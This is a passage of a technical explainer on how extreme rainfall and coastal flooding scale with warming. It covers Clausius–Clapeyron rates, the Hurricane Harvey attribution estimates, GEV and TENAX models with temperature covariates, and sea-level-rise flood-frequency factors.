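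MIT News' *Varied increases in extreme rainfall with global warming* describes a study of simulations from 22 global models, covering 1950 to 2100 under relatively high emissions. For each grid cell, the researchers related rainfall on the wettest day of each year to that year's global temperature. Extreme rainfall increased by 3 to 15 percent per degree of global warming in most regions. Four degrees of warming made it roughly 25 percent heavier in much of North America and Europe, or 5.7 percent per degree when compounded. The increase was larger in parts of the Asian monsoon region and smaller in the Mediterranean, South Africa and Australia.

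Extreme rain decreased over some subtropical oceans, where weaker updraughts must have outweighed the additional moisture. If moisture alone would increase rain by 6 percent per degree of warming, but rain decreases by 2 percent, the air on the wettest day must rise about 7.5 percent more slowly per degree. One likely cause is the widening of the tropics, which moves the dry, sinking air at their edges towards the poles. But this explained only half of the decrease due to winds, and O'Gorman told MIT News that the rest was still something of a mystery.

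The models agreed on the regional pattern. They agreed much less on the size of the changes in the tropics, as in O'Gorman and Schneider's comparison. The range of 3 to 15 percent is therefore better evidence that regions differ than it is of the rate in any tropical country.

The dynamic part also depends on the season. Williams and O'Gorman's *Summer-Winter Contrast in the Response of Precipitation Extremes to Climate Change* covers land in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. Models project a much smaller percentage increase in extreme precipitation there in summer than in winter, because changes in air motion reduce the summer extremes. A city whose drains overflow in July thunderstorms may therefore need a different slope from a river in the same county that floods in January.

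Changes in the winds can also alter the day-to-day rate. *Large anomalies in future extreme precipitation sensitivity driven by atmospheric dynamics* compares this rate in simulations of 1985–2014 and 2071–2100. The rate generally increased over the oceans and decreased over land, and air motion was the main cause of the change over about 81 percent of the globe. Despite the smaller rate over land, the same simulations project generally heavier extremes, so the results do not conflict with those of Pfahl and colleagues. However, even a careful measurement of the rate today may not match a later one.

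Neelin and colleagues argue that separating the dynamic part from the moisture change is artificial, especially in the tropics. Extra vapour releases latent heat, and unless the atmosphere becomes more stable by just enough to offset it, the ascent has to change as well. If they are right, the moisture change helps cause the wind change, and the analyst can't treat the dynamic part as a separate correction unrelated to temperature.

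In one global model that Neelin and colleagues discuss, moisture and air motion both contributed to the increase in once-in-ten-year storms. The contribution from air motion was particularly large in some tropical regions, and it grew further for rarer storms. If this is right, temperature can also serve as a covariate for some of the change due to air motion. But the Clausius–Clapeyron relation does not give the size of that change, so the analyst loses the main benefit of a physical covariate, a slope known in advance.

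### Hurricane Harvey

Hurricane Harvey shows how much air motion can matter in a single storm. It reached the Texas coast on 25 August 2017, moved slowly inland and then barely moved for four days. A gauge at Baytown, near Houston, recorded 1,043 millimetres of rain in three days, and the storm as a whole left more than 80 people dead.

Human-caused warming had raised the temperature of the Gulf of Mexico by about one degree Celsius, so moisture alone would have added about 7 percent to Hurricane Harvey's rain. Several groups estimated the actual increase. World Weather Attribution's *Climate change fingerprints confirmed in Hurricane Harvey's rainfall, August 2017* combined rain gauge records with climate models. *Quantitative Attribution of Climate Effects on Hurricane Harvey's Extreme Rainfall in Texas* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) simulated the storm in more detail, with and without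 the warming. Mark Risser and Michael Wehner estimated the increase statistically from gauge records. *Attributable human-induced changes in the magnitude of flooding* (Wehner and Sampson, 2021) lists their estimate alongside the others.

| Estimate | Increase in rain due to warming | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World Weather Attribution | 15% | 8–19% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20% | 13–37% |
| Risser and Wehner, larger region | 24% | likely at least 7% |
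| Risser and Wehner, smaller region | 38% | likely at least 19% |

Every best estimate is at least twice the CC rate. World Weather Attribution attributes this to the latent-heat feedback proposed for super-scaling, acting here on the circulation of a whole hurricane. Wehner and Sampson also point to Houston's position under the wettest part of Harvey. In simulations of other intense hurricanes, warming changed the storm's structure so that rain increased faster than the CC rate in the wettest parts.

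The case for a rate above CC is good but not conclusive. Two of the four ranges extend down to about 7 or 8 percent. World Weather Attribution found that three-day extremes along the Gulf Coast had become 12 to 22 percent heavier since 1880, but those extremes come from several kinds of storm, not only hurricanes. One of its climate models gave twice the CC rate, another gave the CC rate, and the scientists rejected a third because it did not simulate the region's extreme rain realistically. The Baytown total was far outside the record, with an estimated return period of more than 9,000 years, so any estimate of how warming changed its probability depends heavily on the fitted tail.

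None of these percentages accounts for the storm's most unusual feature, its stall. The total at a fixed point is the rain rate multiplied by the time the storm spends overhead. A storm that moves 10 percent more slowly leaves about 11 percent more rain, roughly what 1.6 degrees of warming would add at the CC rate. No law comparable to Clausius–Clapeyron relates a hurricane's speed to temperature. Wehner and Sampson cite evidence that hurricanes in the North Atlantic and North Pacific have slowed since 1949, but say it is unknown whether warming is responsible. Using a single global climate model, Wang and colleagues projected that storms that stall like Harvey will become more frequent and more intense over southeast Texas through the middle of this century.

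### From rain to river

River records mostly do not show an increase in floods like the increase in extreme rain recorded by rain gauges. *If Precipitation Extremes Are Increasing, Why Aren't Floods?* (Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier, 2018) cites many studies that found little or no evidence of larger floods, and some that found more decreases than increases.

Extreme rain often does not produce extreme river flow. Timothy Ivancic and Stephen Shaw matched days of rain above the 99th percentile with river flow above its 99th percentile across the United States, in an analysis that Sharma and colleagues reproduce. Only 36 percent of the extreme rain events led to extreme flow. The figure was 62 percent when the soil was wetter than its median beforehand, and 13 percent when it was drier.

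These numbers imply that about 47 percent of the extreme rain events fell on wet ground. If drying reduced that share to 37 percent, the proportion leading to an extreme flow would fall from 36 to 31 percent. Extreme rain would then have to become about 16 percent more frequent to keep the number of extreme flows the same.

The effect on flood size depends on how much rain the ground absorbs first. In the simple example in the next table, open land absorbs 40 millimetres of a storm's rain now and 50 millimetres once a warmer climate has dried the soil. Paved land absorbs 5 millimetres in both cases. The remaining rain runs off.

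| Storm | Runoff now | 7% more rain, same soil | 7% more rain, drier soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm on open land | 60 mm | 67 mm (+12%) | 57 mm (−5%) |
| 200 mm on open land | 160 mm | 174 mm (+9%) | 164 mm (+2.5%) |
| 100 mm on paved land | 95 mm | 102 mm (+7%) | 102 mm (+7%) |

If the soil stays the same, runoff increases by a larger percentage than rain, because the ground absorbs the same amount of water from a bigger storm. Slightly drier soil is enough to reduce runoff from the smaller storm. Runoff from the larger storm still increases, because it drops much more rain than the soil can absorb either way. This fits the pattern Sharma and colleagues describe, in which the rarest floods grow with warming while ordinary ones tend to shrink, particularly on big rivers. Even for rare floods, they expect flow to increase by a smaller percentage than rain.

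In basins where snowmelt causes the yearly flood, a warmer winter can lower the spring peak even if the heaviest rain increases, because less snow builds up and it melts earlier. A single temperature covariate would then have to represent two opposite effects on floods, and only the effect through rain has a slope close to seven percent per degree.

A thunderstorm can cover all of a small river basin, or catchment, but only a fraction of a large one, so short, intense storms have more effect on small streams. Hong Do and co-workers found in 2017 that decreases in yearly peak flow outnumbered increases across the world's gauges, but that increases outnumbered decreases in catchments smaller than about 390 square kilometres. Sharma and colleagues suggest that storms are also becoming smaller in area, which would further reduce floods on large rivers. Evidence on this is mixed, and Da Silva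 and Haerter found no shrinkage in warmer storm systems over Germany.

Floods in cities follow changes in heavy rain most closely. Hard surfaces absorb little water and drains carry it away quickly, so the flood peak depends mainly on the heaviest hour or less of rain. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 US catchments in which only about 10 percent had a statistically significant increase in floods, and most of those were urban. Heavier rain was not necessarily the cause, because paving a catchment makes its floods larger even if the rain stays the same.

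Their article is a commentary, and it leaves open how much each of these mechanisms contributes. But so many things besides rain affect floods that river records are a poor test of the CC rate, and the absence of a general increase in floods does not cast doubt on the increase in rain.

During Hurricane Harvey, flooding did increase nearly in proportion to rain. Wehner and Sampson ran a detailed flood model of Houston with the observed rain, then again with each published estimate of warming's contribution removed. A 38 percent increase in rain raised the volume of floodwater across the city by 39 percent, and a 7 percent increase raised it by 7 percent. So much rain fell that the soil filled up early in the storm, and the flat land drained slowly.

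In the case with 38 percent more rain, the flooded area grew by 29 percent, less than the volume did, because some of the extra water only made existing floods deeper. In the low-lying neighbourhoods of South Houston and Pasadena, which collect water from elsewhere, the volume of floodwater grew by 87 percent in the same case and the flooded area by 52 percent. The model correctly identified 78 percent of the places that flooded, but its water levels were about a metre too low on average, so the neighbourhood figures are less certain than those for the whole city.

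The damage is even harder to relate to the rain. Wehner and Sampson attribute about $13 billion of the cost to warming, based on how much it changed the flood. An earlier estimate by David Frame and co-workers attributed three-quarters of the total, or about $67 billion if the storm cost $90 billion, based on how much warming changed the storm's probability. If warming made such a storm four times as likely, three out of four such storms would not have happened without it, so Frame's method attributes the same fraction of the cost to warming. The two estimates measure different effects of warming, and neither is close to seven percent of the total.

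Local conditions will continue to determine how much flooding a given amount of rain causes. In the US flash floods of summer 2025, according to the reporter Chelsea Harvey, concrete forced water into the streets and subways of Chicago and New York, soil loosened by wildfire worsened the flooding in New Mexico, and steep hills sent water rushing into a river in Texas. A temperature covariate contains no information about these conditions.

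### Where the relation is a safe guide

The CC rate is most reliable for rainfall on the wettest day, or few days, of the year, averaged over a large area outside the tropics. For these averages, an analyst can use 6 to 7 percent per degree of global warming as a central estimate, because physics, gauge records and models broadly agree. For a single region, the figure is only a starting point and needs a correction for winds. Over some subtropical oceans it has the wrong sign, and in the tropics the correction may be as large as the rate itself.

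For hourly rainfall, the analyst should first project the dew point at which storms will occur. An increase of 7 percent per degree of dew point is then a reasonable middle value, but it may be too high for moderate extremes and too low for the rarest. The evidence does not support a universal rate of 14 percent per degree.

The Clausius–Clapeyron relation describes rainfall measured at a gauge. It extends fairly well to runoff from small paved catchments and from ground that a very large storm has already saturated. It should not set the slope for floods on large rivers or in snow-fed basins, or for total rain from a hurricane that may stall. Those cases need a separate model of the river or the storm's path, with rain as only one input.

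## Putting the relation into a model of extremes

Extreme rain grows by seven percent per degree, but that rate alone does not show how often a drain will overflow. To estimate this, an analyst has to build the rate into the distribution of annual maxima. This requires deciding which parameters of the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution change, which covariate they follow, and whether to set the slope from physics or estimate it from the rainfall record.

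### A formula from event attribution

Event attribution estimates how much climate change has altered the probability or size of a given kind of extreme. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, describe the method of World Weather Attribution, the group that studied Hurricane Harvey's rain. For extreme rain, they let the location and scale of the GEV both follow temperature:

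μ = μ₀ · exp(αT/μ₀)

σ = σ₀ · exp(αT/μ₀)

Here T is the global mean temperature (not the return period), relative to a baseline and smoothed over four years. The location and scale at the baseline are μ₀ and σ₀, and the shape ξ stays fixed. The slope α is in millimetres per degree, so α/μ₀ is the fractional rate. At 7 percent per degree, α/μ₀ is ln(1.07), or 0.068, so if μ₀ is 60 millimetres, α is about 4.1.

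Philip and colleagues smooth the temperature because El Niño warms the whole planet for a year or so and also shifts rainfall, which would otherwise distort the slope. They chose the exponential by analogy with the Clausius–Clapeyron relation.

Because the location μ and the scale σ grow by the same factor and the shape is fixed, every return level grows by that factor too. For heatwaves, Philip and colleagues instead let only the location change. Applied to rainfall, this would add the same number of millimetres to every return level, so the percentage increase would be smaller for rarer storms.

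Suppose the annual maxima of daily rain at a gauge have a location of 60 millimetres, a scale of 15 millimetres and a shape of 0.1. The 100-year level is then 60 + 15 × 5.84, or about 148 millimetres. The table shows the effect of two degrees of warming under different rules.

| Model | 2-year level | 100-year level | 1000-year level | Return period of 148 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present climate | 66 mm | 148 mm | 209 mm | 100 years |
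| Location only, 7% per degree | 74 mm | 156 mm | 218 mm | 69 years |
| Location and scale, both 7% | 75 mm | 169 mm | 240 mm | 44 years |
| Location 7%, scale 14% | 76 mm | 183 mm | 263 mm | 30 years |
| Location and scale, both 14% | 85 mm | 192 mm | 272 mm | 22 years |

The three models whose location parameter grows by 7 percent per degree give almost the same two-year storm, so ordinary storms hardly help an analyst choose between them. Their 100-year storms differ by up to 27 millimetres.

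When all rainfall amounts rise by the same percentage, the probabilities of extreme storms rise by different factors. If the location and scale parameters both grow by 7 percent per degree, two degrees of warming make today's 10-year storm 1.9 times as likely, the 100-year storm 2.3 times and the 1000-year storm 2.5 times. These factors also depend on the shape parameter, which is 0.1 here. With a shape of 0, today's 100-year storm would have a new return period of 34 years, and with a shape of 0.2 it would have one of 54 years, although the rainfall rises by 14.5 percent in each case. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives no information about the shape, so knowing the slope does not remove this uncertainty.

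Philip and colleagues keep the ratio of scale to location constant to save a parameter. NOAA's Montana pilot instead gave the location and the scale separate slopes, which allows for storms that become more variable but widens the uncertainty. Some studies with large sets of climate model runs support a constant ratio, but gauge records are too short to test it.

The formula also assumes that warming changes how heavy storms are, but not how many there are. *Impact of Global Warming on Extreme Rainfall in Taiwan* (Lin, 2023) separates the two effects by letting temperature affect both the yearly number of days above a high threshold and how far they exceed it. Warming changed mainly the number in the north and south of the island, and mainly the intensity in the centre and east. Lin cites an earlier analysis of the northeastern United States that found more frequent extremes of fairly stable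 intensity. In the worked example, 14.5 percent more rain in every storm raises the 100-year level by 14.5 percent, but 14.5 percent more storms raise it by only about 2 percent. The CC rate applies only to intensity. Separating the two effects requires a second slope, the extra parameter that Philip and colleagues avoid.

In attribution studies α is usually a free parameter estimated from the record, so physics determines only the form of the curve. Philip and colleagues illustrate this with the rain that flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016. The analysts used three-day totals from 19 stations with at least 80 years of data. Because neighbouring stations record the same storms, the 19 provided only about as much information as eight independent ones. The analysts estimated that such rain had become 17 percent heavier since 1900 (95 percent range 10 to 21) and 2.8 times as likely (1.7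 to 3.8). The world had warmed by about one degree, so the fitted slope was more than twice the CC rate.

Under the protocol, analysts usually leave the event that prompted a study out of the fit. They would not have studied Louisiana in 2016 without the flood, so including it would bias the trend upward.

### Choosing the covariate

Global temperature is only remotely connected with any particular storm, and an analyst might hope to do better with something closer to the rain.

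| Covariate | Link to the storm's moisture | Records | Projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean temperature | Indirect | More than a century | The most reliable |
| Local air temperature | Sets the limit on vapour, not the amount | Long, at many stations | Reliable |
| Dew point | Gives the vapour near the ground | Fairly long, at fewer stations | Fairly reliable, but models miss the drying of arid regions |
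| Column vapour | Gives the vapour at all heights | Short if from satellites | Similar to dew point |

Roderick, Wasko and Sharma, in *An Improved Covariate for Projecting Future Rainfall Extremes*, require a covariate to be physically linked to extreme rain and possible to project reliably. They also want its relation with rain to be stable across regions and to hold at the covariate's highest values, which will become more common as the climate warms. Using data from 2002 to 2015, they tested the three local covariates in the table, along with air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, at 109 Australian stations. At each station they estimated how much the 90th percentile of rain on wet days increased with each covariate. The median rate was 1.3 percent per degree for surface air temperature, 2.1 for the temperature higher up and 7.2 for dew point. For column vapour it was 3.1 percent per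 kilogram of vapour above each square metre.

They then measured how much the rate depended on a station's location and climate, using an index from 0 (no dependence) to 1. The index for latitude was 0.75 for the air-temperature rate and zero for the dew-point and column-vapour rates. The dew-point rate still varied with a station's annual rainfall (0.55), while the column-vapour rate depended noticeably only on the average dew point (0.24).

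The rate for air temperature was 3.4 percent per degree on the cooler half of wet days but only 1.3 percent on all wet days, which makes it a poor basis for extrapolating to warmer days. The dew-point rate rose slightly, from 6.3 to 7.2 percent. The vapour rate fell from 4.1 to 3.1 percent per kilogram, at least partly because of the units. If rain is proportional to vapour, one more kilogram adds 10 percent to the rain when the column holds 10 kilograms, but only 5 percent when it holds 20. Using the logarithm of column vapour would avoid this.

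Roderick and colleagues prefer column vapour, partly because it agreed best with climate models. For 2081–2100 under high emissions, the median projected increase in extreme rain was 17 percent using column vapour, 5 percent using air temperature and 29 percent using dew point. The average from global models was 16 percent. But the dew-point projection assumed that dew point would rise by 3.7 degrees, as much as air temperature. If it rose by only 0.65 degrees per degree of warming, as in the earlier land–ocean example, the projection would fall to 18 percent. The projections from all three variables also use day-to-day rates as if they were responses to warming.

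A covariate can fit the record well and still describe long-term change badly. Wasko, Jayaweera and colleagues (2025), in *Using global temperature*, compared covariates by a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Column vapour scored best for storms of every duration, but global temperature better captured how the extremes had changed over the historical period. One likely reason is that column vapour varies with each year's weather, so it can explain why one year's largest storm exceeded another's without capturing the trend.

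The coefficient on local temperature can even have the wrong sign. *Non-Stationary Large-Scale Statistics of Precipitation Extremes in Central Europe* (Fauer and Rust, 2022) models German rainfall since 1950 with time, temperature and two measures of atmospheric circulation as covariates. Summer extremes were less likely in warmer months, probably because hot months tend to be dry and sunny. Yet extremes became more likely over time in every season. An analyst who extrapolated from the summer temperature effect alone would predict that warming makes summer extremes rarer.

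If the covariate changes from day to day, the analyst also has to choose a value for a 100-year storm. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Uncertainty in nonstationary frequency analysis of South Korea's daily rainfall*, using data from 13 sites from 1961 to 2017. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the counterpart of the GEV for amounts above a threshold, to independent daily rainfalls of more than 50 millimetres, and let its scale depend on the day's dew point or air temperature. At Busan, the scale grew by 7.4 percent per degree of dew point, close to the CC rate.

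Lee and colleagues estimated Busan's 100-year rainfall with the dew point held at 20.3 °C, and the uncertainty range, relative to the estimate, was 37 percent narrower than in a stationary model. When they used all the dew points observed on days of heavy rain, the range was wider than the stationary model's at 12 of the 13 sites.

The range is narrower partly because the method fixes the dew point at 20.3 °C. Lee and colleagues chose that value because the two models give the same 100-year level there, and the range leaves out any uncertainty about the choice. The 100-year storm also depends on the whole mix of dew points at which heavy rain falls, so a level calculated for a single dew point is a different quantity.

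A slowly changing covariate avoids the problem because it has one value a year. *Non-Stationarities in Extreme Hourly Precipitation Over the Piave Basin, Northern Italy* (Healy, Prosdocimi and Antoniano-Villalobos, 2025) uses regional temperature smoothed over the years, which tracks local warming but leaves out most of the weather. For the Gulf Coast, Lu and colleagues used the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration to exclude the effects of volcanic eruptions and of El Niño, which influences hurricanes there. Philip and colleagues report that carbon dioxide and smoothed global temperature give almost the same results. With carbon dioxide, though, the analyst needs to know how much warming a doubling of the concentration causes before comparing the slope with the CC rate. At 7 percent per degree, a doubling means 23 percent more rain if it warms the world by three degrees and 31 percent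 more if it warms the world by four.

Smoothed global temperature is therefore a sensible default for the wettest day of the year, even though it is the least direct candidate. The case for dew point is stronger for hourly rain, provided the analyst also models the dew points at which storms occur.

### Fixing the slope, fitting it or using a prior

For a gauge with 60 years of annual maxima, over which the world warmed by one degree, the trend formula given earlier puts the standard error of a fitted slope at about 15 percentage points per degree. A slope fixed at 7 percent per degree has no sampling error, so its only error is the difference between 7 and the true value. The fixed slope therefore has the smaller average squared error whenever the true slope is between −8 and 22 percent, a range that includes the 3 to 15 percent that climate models project for most regions.

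For the storm in the worked example, two degrees of warming at 7 percent per degree gives a 100-year level of 169 millimetres, but fitted slopes one standard error lower or higher would give 125 or 220 millimetres.

Pooling gauges strengthens the case for fitting the slope. If 25 independent gauges shared one slope, the standard error would fall to 3 percentage points, and the fixed slope would be better only if the true slope were between 4 and 10 percent. But gauges in one region are seldom independent. If the 25 gauges provided only as much information as eight independent ones, as in Louisiana, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points.

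Instead of choosing between the two, an analyst can treat the CC rate as a prior, an estimate made before looking at the local record and given its own uncertainty. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

slope = (w₁ · prior + w₂ · fitted slope)/(w₁ + w₂)

Each weight is one divided by the square of the standard error. Suppose the prior is 7 percent with a standard error of 3. A single gauge with a fitted slope of 20 percent and a standard error of 15 would move the estimate only to 7.5 percent. A pooled slope of 12 percent with a standard error of 3 would move it to 9.5 percent.

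The result depends heavily on the width of the prior, because a very narrow prior amounts to fixing the slope and a very wide one to fitting it freely. For daily extremes, a standard error of about 3 percentage points per degree of global warming covers most of the regional differences in climate models. For hourly extremes per degree of dew point, the prior should be wider, because super-scaling in present records may not carry over to a warmer climate. The centre of the prior should also move where the winds are likely to change.

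Tests on held-out data mostly favour caution in fitting slopes. In the Gulf Coast comparison, fitting a separate slope for each gauge performed worst. In the Upper Colorado basin, a fitted slope predicted daily rain across decades better than a fixed slope of 7 percent per degree, but only after normalization.

Fauer and Rust made their model much more flexible. At each station, an automatic procedure chose from 112 possible links between a parameter and a covariate, including curves up to the fourth degree, and kept adding links as long as each improved the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. They then predicted three-year blocks left out of the fit. The model outperformed a stationary one at most durations for annual maxima, but summer and winter maxima showed no clear pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, most differences between the two models were between −0.05 and 0.05, which Fauer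 and Rust consider negligible.

These tests do not directly show which slope is best for a 100-year storm in a warmer climate. Fauer and Rust, for example, fitted their model to years before and after most of the blocks they left out, so the test involved little extrapolation.

### TENAX: storms and their temperatures

*Predicting extreme sub-hourly precipitation intensification based on temperature shifts* (Marra, Koukoula and colleagues, 2024) deals with the problem of which temperature to use by modelling the temperatures of storms directly. Its model, TENAX, combines how intense a storm is likely to be at a given temperature, how often storms occur at each temperature, and how many storms there are in a year.

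They count wet periods as separate storms if at least 24 dry hours lie between them, and take the heaviest ten minutes of each. The intensity x of these ten minutes follows a Weibull distribution, a flexible distribution for positive amounts:

W(x; T) = 1 − exp{ −[x/λ(T)]^κ }, with λ(T) = λ₀ · e^(aT)

T is now the average air temperature in the 24 hours before the peak. The scale λ grows exponentially with temperature, as the Clausius–Clapeyron relation suggests, but Marra and colleagues fit the rate a to local data. They fit the curve only to the most intense tenth of storms, so that drizzle doesn't influence the tail. The shape κ can also depend on temperature, but at Aadorf, the Swiss station they use as their main example, they found no significant dependence and held κ constant.

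Storm temperatures follow a bell-like curve with a flat top and steep sides:

g(T) ∝ exp{ −[(T − m)/s]⁴ }

Here m is the average storm temperature and s the spread. The flat top arises because summer and winter storms each have their own bell curve, and the two overlap. Averaging the intensity distribution over these temperatures gives the distribution for any one storm, and raising it to the power n, the number of storms in a year, gives the distribution of the annual maximum:

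F(x) = ∫ W(x; T) · g(T) dT

G(x) = F(x)ⁿ

If every storm becomes δ degrees warmer and nothing else changes, every return level grows by the factor e^(aδ), and TENAX gives the same result as the attribution formula. The results differ if the spread of storm temperatures or the number of storms changes. Marra and colleagues found that widening the spread by 20 percent had about the same effect as three degrees of warming, and doubling the number of storms had about the same effect as one degree.

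TENAX describes the present climate well. Across eight Swiss stations, its return levels differed from the official ones by an average of 5.3 percent, although it used data from 1981 to 2018 and the official estimates used data from 1960 to 2020. At Aadorf, the fitted intensity rose by 11.8 percent per degree. The model also reproduced the hook there, a decline in extreme rainfall at the highest temperatures, even though intensity in the model rises with temperature without limit. This supports the small-sample explanation of the hook, at least for this station.

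Marra and colleagues also tested the model on past data. They fitted it to Aadorf's data for 1981–1999, then changed only the storm temperatures and the number of storms to match 2000–2018. The average storm temperature had risen by 0.46 degrees, the spread of temperatures by 6 percent and the number of storms by 1.8 percent. The predicted return levels matched the later annual maxima well, and the intensity curve did not differ significantly between the two periods.

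The test is encouraging but limited. According to the model's sensitivities, a 6 percent wider spread has about the same effect as 0.6 to 0.9 degrees of warming, so the wider spread probably contributed more to the predicted increase than the warming did. Each period also has only 19 years of annual maxima, too few to reliably detect even a substantial change in the intensity curve.

To project future rain, TENAX needs only daily temperatures and the number of wet days from a climate model. Climate models simulate both much better than extreme ten-minute rain. Under high emissions, the 10-year level of ten-minute rain rises by 13 to 38 percent by the end of the century, depending on the station. The increase is 13 percent at Lugano and 35 percent at Altdorf, although storms warm by similar amounts, 2.5 degrees at Lugano and 2.7 at Altdorf. Marra and colleagues attribute the difference to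 the local physics of storms. The spread of storm temperatures also widens more at Altdorf, by 10 percent compared with 4 percent at Lugano.

At Aadorf, the 10-year level rises by only 22.5 percent and the 100-year level by only 19 percent. Storms there warm by 2.8 degrees, which at 11.8 percent per degree should raise every return level by 37 percent. The spread narrows by 1 percent and the number of storms falls by 7 percent, but neither change seems large enough to explain the difference.

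The main assumption is that storms at a given temperature will be as intense in the future as they are now. This requires the mix of storm types at each temperature to stay the same. Marra and colleagues consider that reasonable for ten-minute extremes, which are almost all convective. But they fitted the slope to storms from all seasons, and some of the cooler ones were probably stratiform. If Da Silva and Haerter are right about the cause of super-scaling, a slope of nearly 12 percent may partly reflect the change from stratiform to convective rain. Marra and colleagues suggest a version of TENAX with separate intensities and temperatures for each type of storm, which would reduce this problem.

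### A different rate for each return period

The attribution formula applies the same percentage to every return period. Andria, Borga and Marani (2025), in *Thermodynamic Versus Large-Scale Controls on Extreme Precipitation*, argue that this cannot be right for hourly rain. They object that studies of CC scaling consider only local temperature and are vague about what counts as an extreme. For example, the 99th percentile of wet hours is exceeded more often in a wet place than in a dry one, so it has no fixed return period.

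Andria and colleagues instead use the metastatistical extreme value distribution, which defines an extreme by its yearly probability. Like TENAX, it builds the annual maximum from ordinary rainfall, but it gives each year its own distribution and number of events:

G(x) = (1/M) · Σ F_j(x)^(n_j)

Here M is the number of years, F_j is the distribution of ordinary events in year j, and n_j is the number of those events. Because this method uses all the rain that fell, rather than one value per year as the GEV does, it can show how a change in ordinary events affects the extremes.

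A simplified case shows why the rate can depend on the return period. If ordinary events follow a Weibull distribution with scale C and shape w, and there are n of them a year, the R-year level is roughly

x(R) ≈ C · [ln(n·R)]^(1/w)

If warming changes only C, all return levels rise by the same percentage. But suppose C rises by 7 percent and w falls from 0.80 to 0.78, which makes the tail heavier. With 100 events a year, the 2-year level then rises by 13 percent and the 100-year level by 15 percent. If w rose instead, rarer levels would increase by a smaller percentage than common ones. A change in the number of events also has a larger percentage effect on the more common levels.

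In a large set of observations, Andria and colleagues found that thermodynamics was the main control on changes in hourly extremes, and that the rate of change has to vary with the return period. Large-scale circulation mostly controlled daily extremes, in ways that a method based on local temperature cannot capture. A follow-up, *Redefining Clausius-Clapeyron Scaling* (Andria, Borga and Marani, 2026), recommends modelling the processes that produce extreme rain, such as convection and the lifting of air over mountains, instead of relying on simple Clausius-Clapeyron methods.

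The finding about daily rain can be reconciled with the gauge studies in which the wettest day of the year increased at about the CC rate, because those studies took the median over thousands of stations and used global temperature. Changes in circulation that increase rain in one place and reduce it in another could largely cancel in such a median. The CC rate can therefore be a poor estimate for a single valley even if it is a good one for the world, which is a reason to give a local slope a prior instead of a fixed value.

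For short storms, it is unclear whether the rate rises or falls with rarity. TENAX gave a slightly smaller increase for the 100-year storm than for the 10-year storm at Aadorf. Fosser (2024), in *Dynamical Factors Heavily Modulate the Future Increase of Sub-Daily Extreme Precipitation*, instead found larger increases for rarer and shorter storms, and concluded that thermodynamics alone could not explain the changes. Applying one factor to every return period could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rarest storms, and a typical gauge record is too short to show which.

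## Two other physical relations: sea level and injected fluid

Physics gives a slope for the moisture in extreme rain, but not for the winds or the number of storms. Sea level is more tightly related to coastal flooding than temperature is to rain, while the volume of fluid that engineers pump underground is more loosely related to the size of the earthquakes that follow. Sea level and fluid volume are tested, like temperature, against the four properties of a physical covariate.

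### A higher sea under the same storms

The water level at a coast is the mean sea level plus the storm tide, which is the combined height of the tide and the surge that wind and low pressure push ashore. If the mean rises by 20 centimetres and storm tides stay the same, every flood peaks 20 centimetres higher. The slope of flood height against mean sea level is therefore one by geometry and doesn't have to be estimated from flood records. In PreventionWeb's *Rising sea levels will boost moderate floods in some areas*, the climate scientist Robert Kopp explains that with the ocean a foot higher, a surge that used to produce a five-foot flood produces a six-foot one.

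In a GEV, the rise adds to the location and leaves the scale and shape alone. Hunter (2012), in *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, uses the Gumbel distribution, which is the GEV with a shape of zero and fits most sea-level extremes quite well. The average number of times a year that the water exceeds a height z is then

N = exp[(μ − z)/σ]

A rise of Δ changes μ to μ + Δ, which multiplies N by exp(Δ/σ) at any height z. Hunter gives a scale σ of 6 centimetres for Sydney and 12 centimetres for Fremantle, although Sydney's tidal range is more than twice as large. A large but regular tide adds little to σ, because σ measures how much the highest levels vary. The table shows how many times as often the sea would reach a given height at these two ports and on a stormier coast with a scale of 30 centimetres.

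| Rise in mean sea level | Sydney | Fremantle | Stormier coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 cm | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 20 cm | 28 | 5.3 | 1.9 |

After a rise of 20 centimetres, today's 100-year flood would come about every 4 years in Sydney and every 19 years in Fremantle. For this reason, *Doubling of coastal flooding frequency within decades due to sea-level rise* describes coasts with a large σ as buffered. The known slope therefore gives the increase in flood height, but to find the frequency an analyst still has to estimate σ from the local record of extremes.

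Global mean sea level has already risen by a similar amount, about 20 centimetres since 1900, and human influence alone has roughly quadrupled the frequency of historical 100-year events, according to ECO Magazine's *Human-Driven Sea Level Rise Turns Century Storms into Eight-Year Events*. At Fremantle's scale, a rise of 17 centimetres would be enough to quadruple the frequency.

Scientists can project sea level without using flood records, but the projections are uncertain, and the uncertainty itself adds floods. A rise 10 centimetres above the central estimate adds more floods than a rise 10 centimetres below it removes, because the factor is exponential. Hunter calculates how far a sea wall must go up to keep the expected number of floods the same. If the projected rise follows a bell curve with mean Δ and standard deviation s, the answer is

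allowance = Δ + s²/(2σ)

Hunter cites a projection of 50 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of this century, with a 5–95 percent range of plus or minus 26 centimetres, which makes s about 16 centimetres. The second term then adds 10 centimetres at Fremantle and 21 at Sydney.

### Where the slope of one fails

The single multiplier depends on the Gumbel simplification. Howard points out that a Gumbel fit assumes a straight line on a plot of water level against the logarithm of the return period. If the line curves, common and rare floods multiply by different factors. With a scale of 12 centimetres and a rise of 20, the GEV gives:

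| Shape ξ | Factor for the 10-year flood | Factor for the 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The same rise in sea level can therefore increase mainly the number of moderate floods on one coast and mainly the number of severe floods on another. ClimateChangePost's *Sea level rise and storm surges, a complicated relationship* (2018) reports an estimate that US floods with a one percent yearly chance may occur 25 to 40 times as often by 2050.

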